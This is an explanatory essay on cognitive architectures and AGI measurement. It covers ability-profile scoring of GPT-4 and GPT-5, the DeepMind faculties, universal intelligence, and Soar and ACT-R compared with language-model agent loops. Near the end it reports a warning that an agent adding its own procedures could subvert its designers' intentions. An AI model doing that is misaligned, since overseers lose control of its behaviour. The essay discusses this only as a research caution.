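# Cognitive Architecture and Dangerous AI: Which Parts of a Mind General Intelligence Needs, and Which Parts Harm Needs

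## What a cognitive architecture is and what "human-like" can mean

A cognitive architecture is the fixed structure of a mind, or of a program that behaves intelligently: its memory systems, its ways of learning and the cycle by which it chooses what to do next. It does not include what the mind knows or wants at a given moment. Cognitive scientists use the idea to explain human thought, and AI researchers use it to design machines. Both groups have argued for decades about which parts a mind or program needs to count as generally intelligent, meaning competent across the range of cognitive tasks that people can do, including new ones. A second dispute is over whether an AI system needs any of those parts, or any resemblance to a human mind, to do great harm.

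### Fixed structure and changeable knowledge

The term "architecture" comes from computer design, where it means the hardware that makes a machine programmable. The same processor and memory can run a payroll program or a chess program. In *Symbolic architectures for cognition*, Newell, Rosenbloom and Laird (1989) proposed that the human mind is similarly divided into a fixed underlying system of mechanisms and the goals and knowledge a person acquires. Behaviour results from all of these and the person's situation.

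This makes an architecture hard to observe. If it applied a person's knowledge perfectly, an observer who knew the person's goals and beliefs could predict their behavior without knowing anything about the mechanism. The mechanism becomes visible where it falls short, in reaction times, slips of the tongue, visual illusions and lapses of memory. Newell and colleagues see much of psychology as the study of these shortfalls.

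Langley, Laird and Rogers (2009), in *Cognitive architectures*, write that the fixed part usually includes the short-term and long-term memories, the form in which those memories hold their contents, and the processes that use and alter the contents. The contents themselves are not included, so someone who learns Portuguese gains knowledge but keeps the same architecture. They compare the architecture to a building's foundation, roof and rooms, and the knowledge to its furniture.

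Some houses have built-in closets, while in others the owner buys a wardrobe. Similarly, one designer may build planning into the architecture, while another leaves the system to learn it. So the claim that a mind "needs planning" can mean that it must have the ability somehow, or that planning must be there from the start as a separate part. These two claims are often confused, and the second is much stronger. Newell and colleagues saw no reason in principle to prefer built-in functions, since software can supply nearly any intellectual function. In their view, a designer has to build a function into the architecture only because of limits such as speed and reliability.

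### From symbolic programs to language models

Early AI programs worked on symbols, which are explicit expressions that stand for things and can be combined by rules. In 1961 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon presented their General Problem Solver as a simulation of human thought. *How Much Like Us Do We Want AIs to Be?* (Dietrich, Fields and colleagues, 2024) traces the same ambition through the cognitive architectures Soar and ACT-R. In the 1980s many researchers turned to neural networks, which learn from examples by adjusting the strength of connections between simple units. Dietrich and colleagues point out that, despite the name, these units derive from a simplified model of the neuron published in 1943 and drew little on the neuroscience of the 1980s. Langley and colleagues left neural networks out of their 2009 survey because none had shown the breadth they expected of a cognitive architecture.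 Deep learning, which uses networks with many layers, had large practical successes in the following decade. It led to large language models, which handle a far wider range of tasks than any network of 2009.

A language model is a neural network that engineers train to predict text. The network is a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, it receives a stretch of text and computes a probability for every fragment (a word or part of a word) that might come next. An automatic procedure then adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the fragment that actually came next. After an enormous number of these corrections, the weights hold a good deal of grammar, fact and argument, because these help with prediction. Developers usually train the model further to follow instructions and solve problems. When the finished model answers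 a question, it produces one fragment, adds it to the text so far, and runs again. The text it can take into account at one time is its context window, which is roughly its working memory.

Newell's distinction between fixed structure and changeable knowledge fits such a model awkwardly. The network's layout is fixed structure. The weights hold knowledge, but once training ends, they also stay fixed in ordinary use, and only the text in the context window changes. Machine-learning engineers also use "architecture" to mean the network's layout alone, which is much narrower than a cognitive architecture.

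A language model on its own only produces text. To get it to act, developers put it inside an agent loop, also called a harness. This is ordinary software that calls the model repeatedly, gives it tools and records, and carries out the actions it chooses. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, an OpenAI software agent that runs on the user's own machine. Suppose a user asks Codex to fix a bug in a program. The loop sends the model the request and a description of the available tools. The model might output a command to open a certain file. The loop then opens the file, adds its contents to the text and calls the model again, repeating this process until the model outputs a reply to the user. InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026) notes that the loop also has to manage what goes into the context window, because its size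 is limited.

Much of what counts as architecture in Soar or ACT-R therefore sits outside the network. A language model's network may have no lasting memory on its own but gain one when combined with a loop that saves notes to disk.

### Three senses of "human-like"

People who call a system human-like may mean any of three things. It may be human-like in results, performing as people do. It may be human-like in functions, divided into the same abilities, such as memory, planning and judgement. Or it may be human-like in mechanism, working by the same internal processes.

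Cognitive scientists usually keep such claims apart by using three levels of analysis, which the vision scientist David Marr set out in 1982 for explaining any system that processes information. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) applies them to both minds and machines. The computational level describes the problem the system solves and what an ideal solution would be. The algorithmic level describes the representations and steps the system uses to get near that solution. The implementation level describes the physical parts that carry out the steps. Marr used bird flight as an example, since studying feathers explains little about flight without an understanding of aerodynamics.

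A person, a chess engine and a language model can all choose the same knight move in the same chess position, but by different processes. The person recognises a familiar pattern, thinks of two or three candidate moves and follows each a little way ahead. A conventional engine generates the legal moves, searches a vast number of continuations, scores the resulting positions and returns the move with the best score. The language model receives the game as text and outputs a move as text, perhaps after a long written analysis.

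At the algorithmic level these are three different processes. At the implementation level the person has neurons, while the engine and the language model may run on the same kind of computer chip, though that does not make them alike in other respects. At the computational level the person and the engine both solve the problem of finding a move that helps to win under the rules of chess. For the language model, *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* recommends starting from the training objective, which was at first to predict text. A move that is likely to appear in a written game is usually legal and often good, but that objective guarantees neither. Further training on solving problems may narrow the gap.

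Marr's levels and the three senses do not match one to one. Results belong at the top level, the computational one, which *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) aligns with behaviour, meaning which outputs follow from which inputs. Functions lie one step further inside the system. They divide the task into smaller ones, such as remembering the position or looking ahead, but leave open how the system does each. Mechanism covers the algorithm and, on the strictest reading, the physical parts. Architecture has no obvious place among the three levels, and LibreTexts' *Levelling the Field* gives it a level of its own, arguing that its properties distinguish it from both algorithm and implementation.

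Chess programs show that a system can be human-like in one sense and not in another. The best engines beat every human, so their results are not human-like, but they look ahead and judge positions, which are functions that any player would recognise. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) makes the general point that a system may exceed human capabilities while those capabilities remain recognisable. Maia is a neural network trained to choose the moves that human players of a given strength would choose, including their mistakes. Its results are close to those of people, although it has no human eyesight, memories or anxiety under time pressure.

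The evidence from language models is more mixed. In *LLM CHESS* (2025), the best model reached 758 on Elo, the usual chess rating scale, which is about the level of an average online player. But some of the other models lost games only because they failed to follow instructions, by making too many invalid actions or taking too many turns of conversation. *ChessArena* (2025) tested a small language model tuned for chess in fast play, and its share of illegal moves rose from 0.2 per cent to 30.7 per cent when it was not given a list of the legal moves. Hardly anyone who can play decent chess tries illegal moves that often. Newer models may well do better than these 2025 ones, but a score similar to a human's would still leave open whether the same abilities produced it.

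Human behaviour is also an unsafe basis for inferring how the mind works. Psychologists had taken certain patterns in it as evidence that the mind works on symbols. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) argues that neural networks that behave in similar ways undermine much of that evidence, because at least two kinds of process could produce the same behaviour.

### What intelligence requires and what harm requires

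Dietrich and colleagues complain that AI research conflates human intelligence, general intelligence and human psychology. Discussions of danger often add a fourth thing, the ability to cause large-scale harm. But what a system needs to be generally intelligent need not be the same as what it needs to cause such harm, as a few simple cases show.

| | Able to cause large-scale harm | Unable to cause large-scale harm |
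|---|---|---|
| General | An AI system with a skilled person's range of abilities, running in many copies with access to important computer networks | Almost any single person |
| Narrow | A program that can only find and exploit flaws in widely used software | A chess engine |

People tend to forget the upper right-hand cell. Ordinary people are the standard example of general intelligence, but very few of them could cause a catastrophe alone. Harm on that scale depends partly on things outside the mind, such as access, money, helpers and other people's defences. The lower left-hand cell matters because a narrow program can do harm without aims of its own if somebody else supplies them. Many researchers regard motivation as an integral part of intelligence, but Dietrich and colleagues observe that even in advanced deep-learning systems, the motivation has moved from the system to the user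 or trainer. A dangerous capability is therefore an ability that could cause large-scale harm, whether a person directs it or the system acts unprompted.

A part of the mind could therefore matter for generality but not for harm, or the reverse. Lasting memory, for instance, might be necessary for general intelligence but irrelevant to a program that does its damage in an hour.

### Necessary, sufficient and helpful

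A part is necessary for an achievement if the achievement is impossible without it, and sufficient if it is enough on its own. It is helpful if it makes the achievement easier, more efficient or more reliable, but the achievement is possible without it. In chess, for example, a grandmaster's trained sense of pattern, with a little looking ahead, is sufficient for strong play, and so is an engine's wide search. Neither method is necessary, though before strong engines existed, a reasonable person could have thought the human one was.

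Human beings are the only undisputed example of general intelligence so far. A human being has language, a body, emotions, hunger, a childhood and a memory for past events. We know that this combination, given a normal upbringing, is sufficient for general intelligence, but not which parts of it are necessary. Differences among people help a little. Blind people are generally intelligent, for example, so sight is not necessary. But this kind of evidence can only show that a part is unnecessary, and only if some people lack it. Drives can't be tested this way, because nobody can study an adult who grew up without any.

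One generally intelligent machine without emotions would refute the claim that emotions are necessary for general intelligence, but a hundred failed machines without emotions would not prove it, because they might all have failed for some other reason.

Newell and colleagues had met the same problem in computer science. Turing machines, register machines, simple neural nets and several other formal designs can all perform the same range of computations. Because so many different structures could provide an architecture's central functions, no one set of mechanisms had emerged as necessary. Newell and colleagues still listed ten requirements that shape human cognition, from flexible behaviour to a sense of self, and admitted that they did not know what self-awareness is for.

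Researchers have continued to publish such lists. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) lists twenty-three constraints, including embodiment and emotion. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) also uses human cognition as a guide, but cautions that some human processes may not be relevant to machines and that machines are likely to have processes that humans lack.

### The space of possible minds

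The philosopher Aaron Sloman described a space of possible minds in his 1984 essay "The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds". As Shanahan (2018) explains in *The Space of Possible Minds*, it includes the minds that evolved on Earth, minds that may have evolved elsewhere, biological minds that could have arisen but never did, and every artificial mind that people might build. According to the summary in Yampolskiy's *The Universe of Minds* (2014), Sloman saw this space as having many discontinuities, rather than as a smooth scale from less mind to more or a single division between things that have minds and things that do not.

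Sloman's *An Alternative to Working on Machine Consciousness* (2010) distinguishes the space of possible designs from the sets of requirements that designs may meet. The relations between them are complex, with no reason to expect exactly one design for each set of requirements. General intelligence is one such set, and the ability to do large-scale harm is another. Humans show that at least one region of the design space meets the first. The arguments over memory, world models, symbols and drives are about how far that region extends beyond humans, and how much of it overlaps with the designs that meet the second. Sloman thought that researchers were poorly equipped to settle these questions because they lacked good concepts for comparing designs and often used the same word for different things.

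## Dividing general intelligence into abilities and scoring machines on them

One way to compare a machine's mind with a human one is to list human abilities and score the machine on each. Psychologists have worked on such lists for more than a century, mostly to build intelligence tests, but AI researchers took little notice of them. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) calls it surprising that AI researchers argued about "general intelligence" largely without reference to psychology, which already had a definition of it. Since 2025, two groups of researchers have used lists of human abilities to measure machines.

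### How psychologists arrived at their list

Psychologists found the abilities with factor analysis, a statistical method that starts from correlations between test scores. Suppose several hundred people take tests of vocabulary, general knowledge, mental rotation and maze-solving. People who do well on vocabulary usually do well on general knowledge, and people who can rotate shapes in their heads are usually good at mazes. The method attributes each cluster of correlated tests to a factor, a hidden variable on which people differ. Each test has a loading, the strength of its link to the factor. If two tests share one factor and nothing else, their correlation is the product of their loadings, so a vocabulary test that loads 0.8 and a knowledge test that loads 0.7 should correlate at 0.56. The analyst looks for a small set of factors that reproduces all the observed correlations reasonably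 well.

People who are strong in one broad ability also tend to be strong in the others, a pattern psychologists call the positive manifold. A second round of factor analysis, on the broad abilities themselves, gives a single general factor, written *g*.

Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory (CHC) is the standard summary of this work. It combines Raymond Cattell and John Horn's distinction between fluid reasoning and acquired knowledge with a three-layer scheme that John Carroll published in 1993. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) describes the layers as *g* at the top, broad abilities in the middle and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom. One version has sixteen broad abilities, including smell, touch and reaction time. Almost all the major intelligence tests that clinicians give to individuals now follow CHC, explicitly or implicitly.

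### Ten abilities at ten per cent each

*A Definition of AGI* (2025) counts a machine as AGI if it is at least as versatile and proficient in cognitive tasks as a well-educated adult. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, who include the CHC theorist Kevin McGrew, took ten abilities from CHC theory and left out physical ones such as touch and motor skill. Each ability is worth ten points out of a hundred, divided among narrower abilities. In on-the-spot reasoning, induction is worth four points, deduction two, theory of mind (working out what other people know or believe) two, and planning and adaptation one each. The adaptation tests include a card-sorting game where the player has to infer an unstated rule from being told "right" or "wrong".

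Many of the questions are easy for people. In one, Mary picks up a can of crisps in a supermarket and walks to the till, and the machine has to say whether she is likely to know that the crisps inside are mouldy. There is no fixed set of questions. Anyone can choose suitable tests and grade a machine, so two graders may arrive at different scores. Hendrycks and colleagues' own results were these:

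| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

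Hendrycks and colleagues call this kind of profile "jagged", meaning very high in some abilities and very low in others. GPT-5 scored full marks in mathematics but zero in long-term memory storage, because it kept nothing it learned from one conversation to the next.

A year after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. No score for a 2026 model has come to light, so GPT-5's 57 per cent is a poor guide to the systems of late 2026. When the heads of two companies suggested in September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was AGI, AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compared the model with the tests that researchers had proposed. It reported strong results on several tests, but also that nobody had directly tested Astra on some of the other dimensions, and that no empirical test of AGI is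 generally accepted.

### Adding up an uneven profile

GPT-5's total of 57 is the average of its scores on ten abilities, each out of 100: 90, 100, 100, 70, 40, 0, 40, 40, 60 and 30. In an average, a high score on one ability makes up for a low score on another. Hendrycks and colleagues note that a system could total 90 per cent with zero for long-term storage and still be badly impaired by a form of amnesia. They therefore recommend publishing the whole profile of scores alongside the total.

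A geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, penalizes low scores more heavily. One of GPT-5's scores is 0, so its geometric mean is also 0.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, builds a measure on this contrast. He argues that a general intelligence has to be competent in every essential faculty, and that brilliance in some can't replace the others. His formula covers a whole family of means:

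M(p) = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the ten scores, and p sets how much high scores can offset low ones. At p = 1 the formula gives the ordinary average. As p approaches 0 it gives the geometric mean, and at p = −1 it gives the harmonic mean, which penalizes low scores more. If p keeps falling, the result approaches the lowest of the ten scores. Fourati computes the mean for every p from −1 to 1 and averages the results, which amounts to measuring the area under a curve.

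| | p = 1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0 | p = −0.5 | p = −1 | Average over the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| GPT-5 | 58 | 50 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 24 |

Fourati started from a total of 58 for GPT-5, one point above the figure in the table of abilities. A single zero would make the geometric mean 0, so he replaces every zero with one millionth, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16. This result depends on the replacement value. With one billionth, it would be about 8.

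Fourati supports the measure by pointing out that 24 is closer than 58 to GPT-5's scores on ARC-AGI-2, a test of reasoning about unfamiliar puzzles, where two versions of the model scored about 10 and 18 per cent. This is weak evidence, because the two scales measure different things and there was no reason to expect them to agree.

More seriously, the result of strict averaging depends heavily on how the list of abilities is divided. In the sixteen-ability version of CHC, long-term storage and retrieval are a single ability. If Hendrycks and colleagues had kept them together, GPT-5 would have scored 20 on the combined ability, and the geometric mean of the nine abilities would have been 54 instead of 0, without any change to GPT-5 itself.

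People can also fail the strict version. A blind person with perfect scores on the other nine abilities would have an average of 90, a geometric mean of 0, and a score of about 38 on Fourati's measure. Nobody would conclude that this person was less than half as generally intelligent as a sighted one. Penalizing zeros is reasonable only if every ability on the list is essential, and neither CHC nor Fourati's mathematics establishes that. Fourati cautions that any such score must be interpreted in light of the tests used to produce it.

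### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, which came out in March 2026, also has ten headings, but they are different ones. Eight are basic faculties:

- perception
- generation, meaning the production of text, speech or actions
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, which is knowing about and controlling one's own thinking
- executive functions, such as planning, holding back a response and switching between ways of thinking

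The other two, problem solving and social cognition, are composites that draw on several basic faculties at once.

Hendrycks and colleagues list ten abilities, of which three concern memory and one is speed. DeepMind's list has one faculty for memory and one for learning, and treats speed separately because it depends partly on hardware and networks. Planning is worth one point in a hundred on Hendrycks and colleagues' list and is part of one of DeepMind's ten main faculties. Both groups drew on research into human cognition, which evidently leaves much room for choice in how to divide intelligence.

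DeepMind proposes testing in three stages. Evaluators first give the system a broad set of tasks for each faculty. The tasks stay private so that the answers can't have been in the system's training data, and an independent party checks both tasks and results. The evaluators then give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Finally, they calculate the percentage of those people that the system outperforms on each faculty. A system above the median on all ten faculties would match at least half the sample on each one, while a system at the 99th percentile on all ten would match almost anyone in the sample. DeepMind reports the ten percentiles as a profile and does not add them into a total score.

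The framework covers what a system achieves, not how it does so. It can therefore show that a system's results are human-like in each faculty, but not that its mechanisms are. For example, psychologists usually separate short-term from long-term memory, but DeepMind regards these as mechanisms of the human brain that may have no counterpart in a machine. The framework therefore covers only how well a system keeps track of information over time.

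*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* is so far a plan for measurement. Its profiles describe hypothetical systems, and many of the necessary tests did not exist when it was published. DeepMind announced the paper alongside a $200,000 contest to design tests for learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition, the five faculties where it saw the largest gaps in existing tests.

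### A measure that mentions no human being

Shane Legg, one of the DeepMind authors, had already proposed a very different measure with Marcus Hutter in 2007. They called it universal intelligence. An agent, written π, deals with an environment, written μ. At each step the agent chooses an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. The agent's intelligence is then:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π), summed over every environment μ in E

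E is the set of all environments that a computer program could generate, with the total reward in each limited to 1. V(μ, π) is the total reward that agent π is expected to collect in environment μ. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it. The term 2^(−K(μ)) gives simpler environments more weight. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program has a weight of about a millionth. On this definition, a highly intelligent agent does well across an enormous range of environments, especially simple ones.

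The formula doesn't include memory, reasoning or perception. They matter only if they earn the agent more reward. Memory surely would, since in many environments the best action depends on what happened earlier. But we can argue for that from the definition, whereas the lists of human abilities include memory from the start. *What General Intelligence Requires* bases its working definition on Legg and Hutter's because theirs makes no assumption about what a mind is made of.

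Nobody can compute the measure. It covers infinitely many environments and, more fundamentally, it depends on K, the complexity, which no program can calculate in general. If a program could, someone could use it to write a short program that goes through all possible strings of symbols in order, calculates the complexity of each, and prints the first one whose complexity exceeds a million bits. That short program would be far shorter than a million bits, yet it would generate the string, so the string's complexity would be both above and below a million bits, which is impossible.

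Researchers can still approximate the idea by testing agents on a sample of environments. AGI Society lists one such attempt, the Anytime Universal Intelligence Test by José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe. It generates interactive environments automatically and suits agents of very different speeds and levels of intelligence. The formula also depends on human choices. A program's length depends on the programming language, and a strange enough language could give nearly all the weight to whichever environment its designer preferred.

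The same system can pass one measure of general intelligence and fail another. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) examined the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. He checked it against several families of definition, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. Only the definitions based on task performance supported the claim. Those based on a profile of human abilities did not, nor did those, like François Chollet's, based on how efficiently a system learns new skills. Aguilera Briones did the scoring alone, so the exact verdicts are tentative, but he is right that these definitions measure different quantities, so more data on any one of them would not settle the disagreement.

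### Does general intelligence need what people have?

A list of human abilities doesn't show which of them general intelligence needs. Hendrycks and colleagues largely settle that question by definition. If AGI means matching an educated adult across the ten abilities, a system with no long-term storage falls short whatever else it can do. GPT-5's score of 57 per cent is therefore evidence of how closely it resembled such an adult, but not that general intelligence needs long-term storage. DeepMind makes a weaker claim, offering its ten faculties as a hypothesis. It expects that a system with a serious weakness in one of them would fail at some real tasks that most people can do, but says that researchers still have to demonstrate the connection.

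Factor analysis can't fill the gap, because it describes differences between people. An ability that every adult had to exactly the same degree would produce no differences in test scores and so no factor, however essential it was. The method can also find factors that match no component. Across a large sample of cars, top speed, acceleration and fuel consumption tend to rise together, so factor analysis would give a factor for them, even though no part of the car corresponds to it.

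Fourati relies on the positive manifold when he argues that abilities depend on one another. But that pattern comes from people, nearly all of whom have at least some of every ability. Human samples hardly ever include someone with full marks in mathematics and no lasting memory, so they provide little evidence about what a mind with that combination would be unable to do. Abilities may also correlate across machines because some machines were trained with more computation than others. Hendrycks and colleagues cite two studies from 2024 in which the capabilities of a variety of AI systems correlated strongly with the amount of computation used in their initial training.

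A test may also measure one thing in a person and another in a machine. When a child can't supply the missing letter in "do_r", the usual reason is that the child is still learning to read. GPT-4 scored 0 for letters although it could write a good essay, because it received text in fragments of several letters and had trouble identifying the individual letters. The tests of working memory fail in the opposite direction, because they are too easy for a language model. People find it hard to remember a short list of words because they can hold only a few items in mind, but a language model has the whole list in its context window. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both got full marks for working memory with text, even though GPT-5 was much better with long documents. DeepMind treats this as a problem of construct validity, meaning whether a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure.

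Perhaps the most important objection is that a system can make up for a weak ability with something else. A person with a bad memory can keep a diary, and a language model can use a very long context window, notes on disk or a search tool. If the work gets done, the missing ability may not have been needed.

Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and think they create a brittle illusion of generality. A long context window can stand in for long-term storage, for example by holding a software project's entire code, but it takes a lot of computation, can overload the model's attention, and in their view won't work for tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated experience. A search tool can make up for unreliable recall of facts, but a database lookup doesn't give the system a lasting, updatable memory of its own experience. They compare the mind to an engine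 whose power is limited by its weakest part.

This is a good argument that lasting memory helps and that the workarounds of 2025 had limits, but it does not show that memory is necessary. Whether a context window runs out after an hour or a month depends on engineering and can change from one year to the next. The engine comparison also holds only if every part has a job no other part can take over, which is the point in dispute.

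DeepMind is more permissive about tools. It would test the whole system, including any built-in tools, partly because outsiders often can't separate the model from the software around it. It admits that, awkwardly, the same model would then count as more intelligent with better software around it, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. And if a system may search the internet during a test of historical knowledge, the test no longer measures its memory. DeepMind leaves the choice of permitted tools to be made test by test.

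Taking the tools away makes sense for a psychologist who wants to understand a mind, but not for someone worried about harm, because an attacker who has to look everything up may still do the damage. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves list several dangerous kinds of AI that could arrive before AGI, including one able to run sophisticated cyber campaigns against critical infrastructure.

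## The decision cycle, from Soar and ACT-R to language-model agents

Two prominent cognitive architectures, Soar and ACT-R, run on a short cycle that repeats many times a second. The program examines its working memory, chooses one thing to do, does it and starts again. Laird (2022), in *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar*, writes that complex thought arises from sequences of these cycles, with no extra modules for planning or language. Language-model agents also run in a loop, which has revived an old argument about whether the intelligence comes from the fixed structure or from what the system has learned.

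### One cycle in Soar

John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom created Soar at Carnegie Mellon University in the early 1980s. Laird writes in *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (2022) that Soar is meant to provide fixed building blocks for AI agents whose abilities approach those of people. A Soar program's knowledge of how to act consists of rules, also called productions, each with conditions and actions. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2023) illustrates productions with a thermostat that Newell and Herbert Simon described in 1972. One of its rules turns on the furnace if the temperature is below 70 degrees and the furnace is off.

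The Soar manual uses a toy task with three blocks, A, B and C, on a table. Suppose the goal is a tower with A on top, B in the middle and C at the bottom, and a robot arm can move one block at a time. A cycle has five steps:

1. **Input.** Perception puts a description of the scene into working memory. Each element has three parts, such as "A, on, table".
2. **Proposal.** All the rules whose conditions match fire at the same time. One rule might propose moving a block onto another if neither has anything on top of it. This gives six proposals, because each of the three blocks could go on either of the other two. Soar's term for a possible action is an operator.
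3. **Selection.** Other rules compare the proposed operators. They can reject one, prefer one to another, or give each a value based on past rewards. If there is a clear winner, Soar selects it.
4. **Application.** Further rules carry out the operator by changing working memory or preparing a command for the arm.
5. **Output.** The arm moves the block, and the next cycle starts from the new scene.

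The selection step can fail. If the program has only the rule above, it has no reason to prefer any of the six moves, which is called an impasse. Impasses also occur when no rule proposes an operator, or when the program has selected an operator but has no rules for applying it. Soar responds by creating a substate, a new area of working memory that records what went wrong. In the substate, Soar uses the same five-step cycle to try to resolve the impasse, but it doesn't have to act in the outside world.

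In the blocks task, the program can use the substate to try out moves before the arm touches anything. The finished tower has A on B, but if the arm puts A there first, it has to take A off again before it can move B onto C. Moving B onto C first and then A onto B finishes the tower in two moves. If the program can't choose between moves during this search, it opens another substate inside the first. Once the search returns a preference for moving B onto C, Soar deletes the substate and the arm moves the block. The program has planned without a planning module, although it did need rules describing what each move would do.

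Soar also learns from the episode, through chunking. It traces which facts and rules led to the result and combines them into one new rule. Here the rule would be roughly that if A belongs on B, B belongs on C, and all three are clear on the table, the program should prefer moving B onto C. The rule wouldn't include the colour of the blocks, because the search didn't depend on it. The next time the program faces this choice, the rule fires during selection, so there is no impasse.

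### ACT-R and human timing

John Anderson designed ACT-R mainly to model human behaviour, whereas Soar's main purpose is to build capable agents. This explains many of the differences between them. Soar's working memory can hold any number of elements, while ACT-R's is a fixed set of buffers that each hold one item, such as the current goal or the most recently recalled fact. ACT-R's rules can examine only these buffers, so a program planning the tower couldn't examine many imagined arrangements at once. It would have to store some of them in long-term memory and retrieve them when needed.

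ACT-R also fires only one rule at a time. If several match, it chooses between them using their utility, an estimate based on past rewards. Laird puts one such step at about 50 milliseconds in models of human behaviour, so twenty steps in a row should take a person about one second, plus any time for recalling facts, looking and moving. Recall takes longer for facts used less often or less recently. Researchers compare these predictions with people's response times and fit the model's settings to the data, so a model can give the right answers and still be wrong about how people reach them.

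The two architectures also differ in how fast they acquire skills. ACT-R merges pairs of rules that fire in succession, but a merged rule starts with a low utility, so ACT-R has to learn it several times before using it. Soar can use a new rule immediately. Researchers who wanted Soar to model human procedural learning closely had to change it so that it needed repetition too. Soar's learning therefore resembles people's in function but not fully in mechanism.

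### What the Common Model claims

In 2017, Laird, Christian Lebiere and Rosenbloom published an outline of what such architectures had in common, now known as the Common Model of Cognition. It has five components: perception, motor control, working memory, and two long-term memories, one for skills and one for facts. The other components communicate through working memory. The skill memory can read and change everything in it, while the fact memory exchanges information with it only through a buffer. The model also includes sixteen assumptions about how the components work.

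*Mapping Neural Theories of Consciousness onto the Common Model of Cognition* (2025) describes the Common Model as an evolving consensus about what an architecture must have for humanlike cognition. "Humanlike" covers human minds and any others similar enough for researchers to model in a comparable way. The model leaves open whether a very different machine could be generally intelligent without these parts. Its developers also don't claim that the five components are sufficient, and they have kept proposing additions. *A Proposal for Extending the Common Model of Cognition to Emotion* (Rosenbloom, Laird and colleagues, 2024) argues that any complete model of a humanlike mind must combine cognition with emotion. *A Proposal to Extend the Common Model of Cognition with Metacognition* (Laird, Lebiere and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding thinking about one's own thinking.

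Brain imaging gives the model some support, though only as an account of how people think. *Towards a Predictive Processing Implementation of the Common Model of Cognition* (2021) cites a study of scans from 200 people doing seven tasks, in which activity across brain areas was correlated in ways that fitted the model's modules and their connections.

### The same parts in a language-model agent

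Sumers and colleagues compare a language model to a set of Soar-like rules. The earliest production systems rewrote strings of symbols using rules such as XYZ → XWZ, which replaces Y with W wherever Y appears between X and Z. A language model receives a text X and adds a continuation Y, which can be written X → XY. It assigns a probability P(Y|X) to each possible continuation, so it behaves like an enormous collection of rules from which it samples one. The model acquires its equivalents of the classical rules from training text and can respond to far more situations, but engineers struggle to read them in its billions of weights, whereas programmers could read the rules they wrote by hand.

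A set of rules also needs a mechanism that determines when each rule applies and what happens to its result. Soar uses a decision cycle for this, and Sumers and colleagues propose organising language-model agents in much the same way. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) reduces the design to a formula in which an agentic language model equals a language model plus a harness.

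| Part | In Soar | In a typical language-model agent | Learned, coded or missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Symbols from sensors | Text, images and the results of tools | The model learns to interpret them; code delivers them |
| Working memory | A network of symbols | The context window and any variables in the harness | Code manages it |
| Skills | Rules | The model's weights and the harness's procedures | Weights learned; procedures coded |
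| Facts and past events | Two separate long-term memories | Weights, files, databases and logs | Weights learned; external stores coded and optional |
| Action | Commands to the motor system | Tool calls | The model learns to write them; code executes them |
| Choosing an action | Rules compare proposals | The model usually produces one action | Mostly learned; explicit comparison often missing |
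| Impasse and chunking | Built in | Retries, saved notes and saved programs | Partly coded; the full combination usually missing |

To make Soar stack blocks, a programmer writes rules about blocks, and the program adds to them by learning. In a language-model agent, nearly all the knowledge about a task comes from the model's training, and the loop may contain none. Soar also separates skills from facts, while a language model stores both in the same weights.

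The selection step can be very simple. ReAct, an agent design from 2022, has the model write reasoning and then one action, which the loop carries out without comparing alternatives. Tree of Thoughts, from 2023, is closer to Soar's search in a substate. The model generates several possible next steps and rates them, while ordinary code explores the more promising ones and backtracks from dead ends.

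Voyager, a 2023 agent that plays the video game Minecraft, has something like Soar's chunking. When a program succeeds at a task, Voyager saves it in a library for later use. A program for fighting a zombie can then call one for making a stone sword. But Soar derives a new rule from the steps that produced a result, while Voyager relies on the language model to write the program and to judge from the game's feedback whether it worked. Sumers and colleagues warn that letting an agent add to its own procedures is much riskier than letting it store facts or experiences, because a new procedure can introduce bugs or allow the agent to subvert its designers' intentions.

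Fan and Lan (2026) made a more systematic comparison in *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents*, checking mechanisms from ten older architectures against eight general agent frameworks and forty-two specialised systems. They graded each counterpart on a five-level scale, from little more than a shared name to a mechanism that improves its own future control through experience. In nine of the ten cases, they found at least one system where the mechanism controlled what the agent did. The grades are provisional because one person assigned them. They graded the best example of each mechanism, so an ordinary commercial agent may have far less.

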